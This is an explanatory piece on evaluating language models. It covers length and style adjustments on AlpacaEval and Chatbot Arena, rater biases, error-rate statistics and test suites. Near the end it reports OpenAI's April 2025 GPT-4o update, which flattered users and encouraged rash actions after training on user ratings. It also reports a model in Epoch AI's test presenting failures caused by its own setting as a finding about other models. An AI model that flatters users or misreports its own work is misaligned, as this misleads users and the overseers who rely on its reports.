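AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length could easily change its scores. They used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when they told it to be concise.

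Their regression has a model term, a length term and a term for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length term applies tanh to the length difference, which flattens large values, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and two count as 0.96. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all instructions.

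| Model | Average length, characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | Up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |

Proprietary models with short answers mostly rose, while the models that fell most were open models trained on preferences, whose developers may have been targeting AlpacaEval. The detailed and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo now scored 51.6% and 41.9%, much closer together than before.

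The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The arena's ranking at the time did not adjust for length, so it included any preference voters had for long answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that length influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than people's, but it doesn't show that a good evaluation should ignore length.

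Developers can game the adjusted score too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the answer length requested.

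### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression that includes the differences between two answers in length and in the numbers of Markdown headings, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the two answers' total before standardising it. A gap of 20 tokens therefore becomes 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

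Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature had one above 0.031. The table shows how some models' ranks changed under different controls.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first three models shared sixth place in the raw ranking but were up to 14 places apart after the adjustment.

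The site, now called Arena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard began showing unadjusted scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to include the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

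In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for the advantage an answer gets from appearing on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets from being made by the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Correcting for position is easier to justify than correcting for length, because appearing on the left can't make an answer more useful.

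Style control has not removed the incentive to tune models to please voters. Meta entered a Llama 4 model that the site described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the arena.

### Where the adjustment goes wrong

A length coefficient includes the effect of anything that tends to come with length. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds *β* to the log-odds by itself and also comes with *ρ* units of useful content, each of which adds *δ*. A regression without a measure of content will give a length coefficient of about *β* + *ρδ*.

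If *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.6, the coefficient is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, as in the first example. At the average difference of 0.8, length itself adds 0.16 to A's log-odds and the extra content adds 0.24. Removing only the effect of length would leave 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34, a win rate of about 58%. The regression gives 52% because it also removes the effect of the useful content.

Features that the regression leaves out cause the opposite problem. If A also sounds more confident than B and raters like that, the 52% still includes the benefit of sounding confident.

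*What Wins a Vote?* uses votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, to show how much the results depend on which features the regression includes. When the regression included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text went with 20.4% higher odds of winning. Adding length and several measures of language reduced the figure to 11.0%. Vocabulary variety within 50-word windows, which LMSYS's original regression didn't include, had a larger association of 16.8%.

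The next table shows how far three models moved under two versions of the adjustment. The fuller version uses about 7% fewer votes because some answers lacked measurements.

| Model | Formatting only | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Down 19 | Down 48 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | Down 21 | Down 33 |
| GPT-5.3 | Up 18 | Up 43 |

A single length coefficient can also be wrong for most answers. Among comparisons of relatively short answers, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, but the increase in odds was only 6.3% among longer answers. An average coefficient would correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

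If the adjustment mostly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models in both the rankings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six individual benchmarks, but all these differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results therefore provide no evidence that the adjusted rankings measure capability better.

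The comparison left out some of the models whose rankings changed most under style control. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, but neither model had a matching entry in the index. Benchmarks also measure only part of what makes an answer helpful.

*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw win rate describes the answers users will get, while the adjusted rate predicts what would happen if the models wrote equally long answers. Because the models didn't write such answers, a developer considering making model A more concise should generate the shorter answers and have people judge them.

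### Experiments on what sways raters

Votes collected in ordinary use can show strong patterns without showing what causes them. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay as a sign of more careful thought, but slower models may also have given better answers. Testing these explanations requires an experiment that deliberately changes one feature.

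In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied assertiveness to separate style from quality. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way, on tasks such as summarising news articles and explaining how to do something. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table leaves out refusals.

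| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so each of their rates has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two columns in the last row is far too large to be chance.

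A separate group of raters scored overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. A preference study could therefore favour a model that states its errors confidently. An evaluator who suspects this should have someone fact-check the model's answers.

Answer length affects how well people notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether model answers of three lengths were correct. When the answer was wrong, the estimated chance that a participant rejected it was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. The experiment didn't measure which answers people preferred, but it suggests that adding length can help raters up to a point, perhaps by giving them more reasoning to check, and that a linear adjustment for length would miss this pattern.

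In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji planted different kinds of flaws in answers and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is short, but may have to look something up to find a factual error.

LLM judges don't always favour length more than people do. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about software code, compared scores from a panel of language models with scores from a panel of people. The gap between the two panels' scores correlated with answer length at only 0.179, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap. This effect is much weaker than the effect of length in AlpacaEval, possibly because answers about code are easier to check. The correlation also doesn't measure any preference for length that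 the two panels share.

Training on human votes can amplify the effect of raters' preferences on a model's answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used human votes to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then trained a language model to earn high rewards. The language model's answers became much longer than those the reward model had learned from, and contained more Markdown. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned the raters' preference for length and that the language model earned higher rewards by writing longer answers. A developer who compares models before and after this kind of training should expect their answers to differ in length.

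### Alternatives to the regression

An evaluator can put a length limit in the prompt, such as "Answer in at most 150 words". This makes sense if the product will have the same limit. Otherwise the study measures how the models perform under a limit that users won't impose. A limit can also make a model leave out useful content. In the AlpacaEval experiment, concise answers from GPT-4 Turbo lost to its ordinary ones even after the length adjustment, although the adjustment may have been incomplete.

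Another option is to use only pairs with answers of nearly equal length. This avoids any assumption about how length affects votes, but it can discard most of the data. If the length differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 standard deviations, as in the first example, only about 6% of pairs are within a tenth of a standard deviation of equal length. Collecting 3,136 votes on such pairs would take about 54,000 comparisons without ties, compared with 5,100 for the regression. The matched prompts would also be unusual, because they are the ones on which a wordy model happened to give a brief answer.

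Dubois and colleagues also tested a looser length correction, which averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate when it is shorter. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, almost as high as the regression's. But it was much easier to game: cutting off bad answers raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

A better matched pair is two versions of the same answer. An editor can remove the padding from 200 of model A's answers without removing any facts, and raters can compare the edited versions with the originals. If they choose the originals 60% of the time, length alone probably sways them. Formatting is even easier to test, because a script can remove the bold and heading markup. *What Wins a Vote?* calls for arenas to run such experiments.

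The evaluator can also ask separate questions about correctness and style. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores depended heavily on whether a model had refused to answer and much less on factual errors, so a single preference question can hide mistakes. But raters find it hard to judge each quality separately. In the same study, raters marked an answer as factually wrong more often when it belonged to a different prompt, even though they were instructed to judge its facts regardless of the request.

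Question order also matters. Raters who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. It is safer to have one group state a preference and another check the facts, preferably with sources or expert knowledge. The evaluator can then add the difference in correctness to the regression, so that its effect is not attributed to length.

### When extra text lowers a model's rank

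In some evaluations, extra text hurts a model. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined eight language models' translations from the 2024 WMT competition. They called an output verbose if the model refused to translate, offered several translations or added comments. GPT-4 and Aya 23 were almost never verbose, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was verbose most often. Its extra text was often a list of alternative translations for a short, ambiguous input.

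The researchers then removed every text on which any model had been verbose, which was less than 13% of the total in each language. Gemini was now in the top group on the automatic metric MetricX in six of eight languages, up from two. Human scores changed too. The table gives average error penalties for German translations, so lower is better.

| Model | All texts | Without texts that led to verbose outputs |
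|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 |

Gemini rose from third to first among these four models, although the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. A small number of texts had a large effect. If the researchers removed 13% of the German texts, Gemini's average penalty on the removed texts must have been about 8 points, against about 1.5 for GPT-4. Raters had marked the extra text inconsistently, as additions, omissions or not a translation at all, with penalties ranging from 5 to 25 points.

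Briakou and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluation unfairly penalises verbose models. That is reasonable when a model lists two correct translations of an ambiguous phrase, but a refusal leaves the user with no translation. Removing both kinds of output hides real failures, especially for Claude, whose verbose outputs were mostly refusals. The researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini, and used Gemini to find the verbose outputs, though in a manual check they found that about 90% of the flags were correct.

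They note in a footnote that a simpler remedy, telling the models to "output the translation and nothing else", works quite well. An evaluator who finds extra commentary during the screen can add such an instruction, collect the translations again and count any remaining refusals as failures.

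## Writing a description of a model's behaviour

Even when adjusted for length, a win rate shows only which of two models raters preferred. A hospital that drafts patient letters with a model also needs to know how often a letter will contain an invented fact, and which letters its staff should check most carefully. To find out, the evaluator has to combine the automatic measurements and the raters' votes with a close reading of the outputs.

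### The evaluation report

Gehrmann and colleagues propose a standard form for such a description, the evaluation report. It would be part of the model card, a document in which a developer records what a model is for and how it performs. It contains:

- scores on several datasets from several metrics, with notes on how researchers collected each dataset
- a human evaluation that documents the questions and the people who answered them
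- the rates of specific errors, such as spelling mistakes or facts that the source doesn't support
- results on altered or unusual inputs, such as text with scanning errors or on new topics
- the outputs, scores and human judgments themselves, for others to download

The last item takes the least work to provide, but researchers rarely provide it. Among the 2021 papers that Gehrmann and colleagues checked, 2 of 65 released their outputs on the test set, and 1 of the 48 with a human evaluation released the raters' judgments. Without the outputs, nobody can go back and count a type of error that seems important only later. Instead of real patient letters, which it can't publish, a hospital can release letters that the model wrote from invented notes.

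### Claims with a condition, a change and a margin

Gehrmann and colleagues give an example of the kind of claim they want. When a model summarises articles from its usual news source but about COVID-19, "we expect quality drops of 20±5% according to BLEURT", a neural metric trained on human ratings. The claim would also include the percentage of summaries that non-expert raters could not understand, which they leave blank because the example only illustrates the form.

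This claim specifies a kind of input, an expected change and a margin of error, so anyone with new COVID-19 articles can check it. A claim that a model has "higher overall quality" is much harder to check because it leaves out the inputs and the size of the improvement.

The example has weaknesses, though. A 20% drop in BLEURT means little to someone who reads the summaries. Articles about COVID-19 may also differ from older ones in length or difficulty, so the topic may not explain the whole drop. The metric may also be less accurate on unfamiliar topics. Subtracting one score from the other removes an error that is the same for every summary, but not one that changes with the topic.

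Changing one thing in each input gives a clearer result. Suppose the hospital takes 200 patient notes and makes a copy of each with the drug names abbreviated. The model writes a letter from each version, and a pharmacist checks all 400 letters.

| | Abbreviated note: letter correct | Abbreviated note: letter has an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Original note: letter correct** | 156 | 24 |
| **Original note: letter has an error** | 6 | 14 |

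The error rate rises from 20/200 = 10% to 38/200 = 19%. Only the 24 notes where abbreviation introduced an error and the 6 where it removed one affect the difference. With *b* = 24, *c* = 6 and *n* = 200, the standard error is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(30 − 1.62)/200 = 2.7 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points. The hospital can therefore tell its doctors that abbreviating drug names raises the share of letters with an error by 9 ± 5 percentage points. If it had used two separate sets of 200 notes, the margin would have been about 7 points.

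### Building a list of error types

To describe a model's errors on ordinary inputs, the evaluator first groups the outputs by type of input, using the labels assigned at the start of the screen. The hospital might separate appointment letters, test results and discharge letters. Someone who knows the subject then reads perhaps 50 randomly chosen letters without a checklist, writes down everything that is wrong and sorts the notes by type of error.

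Error types should match what users need to know. "Hallucination", for example, covers different errors. Gehrmann and colleagues describe research on summaries that separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't contain. An intrinsic hallucination might turn a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor". An extrinsic addition may be true and even useful. In a patient letter, a correct sentence about what a drug is for could be welcome, while an invented appointment date could make someone miss treatment, so the hospital should count these separately.

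Two people should then mark the same letters to test the definitions. Suppose two nurses check 100 letters for unclear instructions. Both flag 12 letters, each flags 8 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 72. They agree on 84%, which sounds high. But each nurse flags 20% of the letters, so they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached:

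(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is 0.5, the nurses should discuss the 16 letters they disagreed on and write a more precise definition.

Once the evaluator has settled the list of error types, the readers mark a new sample. The first 50 letters can't count towards the rates, because the evaluator used them to choose the error types. A rare mistake that happened to occur in those 50 would look more common than it is.

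### Putting an interval around each rate

Suppose the readers mark 300 new letters of each kind and count those with an invented fact.

| Kind of letter | Letters with an invented fact | Rate | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 30 of 300 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| Test results | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Appointment | 0 of 300 | 0% | Up to 1.0% |

The usual formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when there are few errors. For the test results it gives −0.1% to 2.1%, and a rate can't be negative. The first two intervals in the table instead use Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of outputs and *z* is 1.96:

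(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the evaluator finds no errors, they can only give an upper limit on the error rate, which is about 3/*n* by the rule given earlier. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 letters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. The 3 in the rule appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters without an error.

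This limit assumes that the readers notice every error, but Hosking and colleagues found that people miss many factual errors, especially in confident prose. If the readers catch only 60% of invented facts, the limit rises to 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%. The evaluator can estimate the readers' detection rate by planting known errors in the sample.

The 300 letters must also come from different notes. If the model writes five letters from each of 60 notes and makes the same mistakes in all five, the sample counts as only 60 letters and the limit is about 5%.

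The hospital's statement should include these conditions. It might read: "Readers found no invented facts in 300 appointment letters, each written from a different patient's notes. For similar notes, the true rate is probably below 1%, or below 1.7% if readers missed 40% of such errors."

### Error marking compared with preference votes

Preference votes are very inefficient for finding rare errors. Suppose models A and B are equally good, except that A states a dangerous dose in 1% of letters and always loses those comparisons. A's win rate is 0.99 × 50% = 49.5%. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point with 80% power takes (1.4/0.005)² = 78,400 decisive votes. A pharmacist who reads 300 of A's letters has a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous dose.

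Votes are more useful for qualities that are hard to define. A letter about a serious diagnosis can be accurate and complete but so cold that patients would hate to receive it. Raters can choose the kinder letter without a definition of coldness. If the evaluator also asks for one-sentence reasons, some may suggest new types for the error list.

Error marking depends more on who does it. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend MQM, a detailed scheme for marking translation errors, but only for researchers who can afford expert raters. Ratings can be inconsistent when raters don't share an understanding of what counts as an error, as happened with Serbian at WMT25.

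Marking 900 letters at five minutes each takes 75 hours, more than the 60 hours of voting needed to detect a 55% win rate. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that evaluation reports should not take much extra effort, because researchers can reuse existing tools. That is plausible for automatic scores and altered inputs, but a person still has to read and mark the letters.

Neither method shows whether the text achieves its purpose. To test this, the hospital could ask patients to read a letter and explain when to take their medicine. Researchers call this extrinsic evaluation because it measures the text's effect on people. Gehrmann and colleagues want more of it, and estimate that at least 90% of recent systems in their field relied on intrinsic evaluation, which judges only the text.

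### What targeted test suites add

A test suite is a fixed collection of inputs that each test a particular behaviour. It can include situations that a random sample would almost never contain, such as a patient allergic to the drug in the notes. The developer can rerun it after every update.

Test suites are easiest to write when the right answer is known. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, adding "not" to one of them should change the answer, but replacing the same name in both should not. There is no single right way to write a letter, but the evaluator can change a detail in the notes that must also change in the letter. If the hospital changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in 200 invented notes, a script can check whether each letter gives the new dose. This takes hardly more work than counting words, and it measures correctness.

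Other suites test whether a model can handle combinations it has not seen. ToTTo, a dataset for writing sentences about highlighted table cells, reports separate results for familiar and unfamiliar combinations of table columns. Results on the unfamiliar combinations were more than 60% lower, a weakness that a single average would partly hide.

A test suite covers only the failures somebody thought of, and its failure rate isn't the rate users will experience. If a model mishandles 30% of the allergy cases and allergies matter in 2% of letters, the fault affects about 0.6% of letters. The description should give both the 30% and the 0.6%.

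### Using a language model to find differences

Human readers can miss patterns that appear only across many outputs. *VibeCheck* (2024) uses a language model to look for them. A "vibe" is a difference in character between two models' outputs, such as a friendlier tone. In the standard set-up, the language model proposes vibes over three rounds, examining 20 samples per round in batches of five. A regression then selects the ten vibes that best predict which model wrote an answer.

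The researchers tested these ten vibes on prompts the method had not used. They used Cohen's kappa to check whether judges applied each vibe consistently. They also measured how accurately the vibes predicted which model wrote an answer and which answer people preferred. Finally, they compared the vibes with differences that human annotators had found and with a fixed list of common criteria.

An evaluator should distinguish predicting which model wrote an answer from predicting which answer people will vote for. If model A ends every answer with a question, that could identify A almost perfectly and have no effect on votes. The method is also poorly suited to rare faults. A fault in 1% of a model's outputs has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 60 samples (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Even if it appears, it will help little in predicting which model wrote an answer, so the regression is unlikely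 to select it.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares models by the probability each one assigns to each word in existing text, so it doesn't need to collect answers from them. It looks for groups of words in similar contexts on which the models perform differently, and labels each group. For example, it might find that one model is better at predicting the unit after a number. It uses words because tokens are harder for people to interpret and differ between models, while phrases and sentences are hard to identify in some kinds of documents.

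The results can be very specific, but they show which text a model predicts well, and users care more about what it writes. An evaluator also needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for existing text.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that prompting a language model to describe the differences between models can work about as well as more complex techniques.

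Whichever method the evaluator uses, the output is a list of suggested differences to check. People should count how often each difference appears in new answers, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If there are many suggested differences, the corrections for multiple tests apply too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update mentioned earlier passed a preference test despite a serious fault that went unmeasured. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

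The update made several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user test before the release had favourable results, but it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it was not an independent check.

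OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model.

The usual descriptive signals would probably not have revealed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the update, describes a case from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with slogans praising hunger. Such an answer is in the right language and contains no insults for a toxicity classifier to detect.

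Comparing the model's use of stock phrases or positive sentiment with the previous version's might have shown that it had started to praise users more, but this is a guess because OpenAI has not published such counts. The counts would mostly have confirmed the change in tone that OpenAI's testers had already noticed. They might have made the testers' concern harder to dismiss, but somebody would still have had to read the answers, because a warmer tone can be an improvement.

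The test suggested earlier, which counts how often the model agrees with a user who is wrong, would have been more informative. The evaluator could ask 300 factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer. If the old version switched to the user's answer 30 times and the new one 75 times, the rate would have risen from 10% to 25%. A script can do most of the counting. But this test covers only agreement about facts. To find out whether a model encourages an angry user to do something rash, an evaluator needs people to judge its replies in conversations where that could happen.

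OpenAI now says it will hold back a model over qualitative concerns even when user comparisons look good, and it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promises to explain known limitations when it announces updates, which would give users part of the description that Gehrmann and colleagues want.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has twice tested whether AI models can do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Each model got its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

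The score is the share of listed requirements for human employees that a model met. The two highest-scoring models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing an employee. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

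*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. The table compares the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in both rounds with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Round | Models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 166 and 169 | Both about 65% |
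| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Nearly equal | 82% and 65% |

In October the OpenAI model was slightly ahead on the index, but the two models did equally well at Epoch's work. In November they were level on the index, as Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *AI #195*, but 17 points apart on Epoch's work. Someone who knew only the index scores would not have predicted either result.

The 17-point gap is uncertain because it comes from a small number of tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference would then have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so the true gap could be anything from almost zero to about 34 points.

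Another test of professional work ranked the models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields such as law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. A breakdown of the index had already shown this weakness in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A company that wants a model to write code can use separate scores like these to spot such a weakness with little effort.

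The scores don't reflect the weaknesses that Epoch's staff found when they read the work. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. An employee who knows this can ask for several drafts and choose between them personally, but wouldn't learn to do so from a score of 65%.

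Simple automatic metrics could have pointed to some of these faults. Counting revisions in the model's activity log would have shown that it stopped at a first attempt, and measuring the similarity between its proposals and Epoch's published articles might have revealed recycled ideas. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart that was too crowded to understand easily, which counting the labels might have flagged.

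But a signal only helps if someone interprets it correctly. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. The share of empty answers is a simple descriptive signal, and GPT-6 Astra noticed it, but it reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities when its own setting had caused them.
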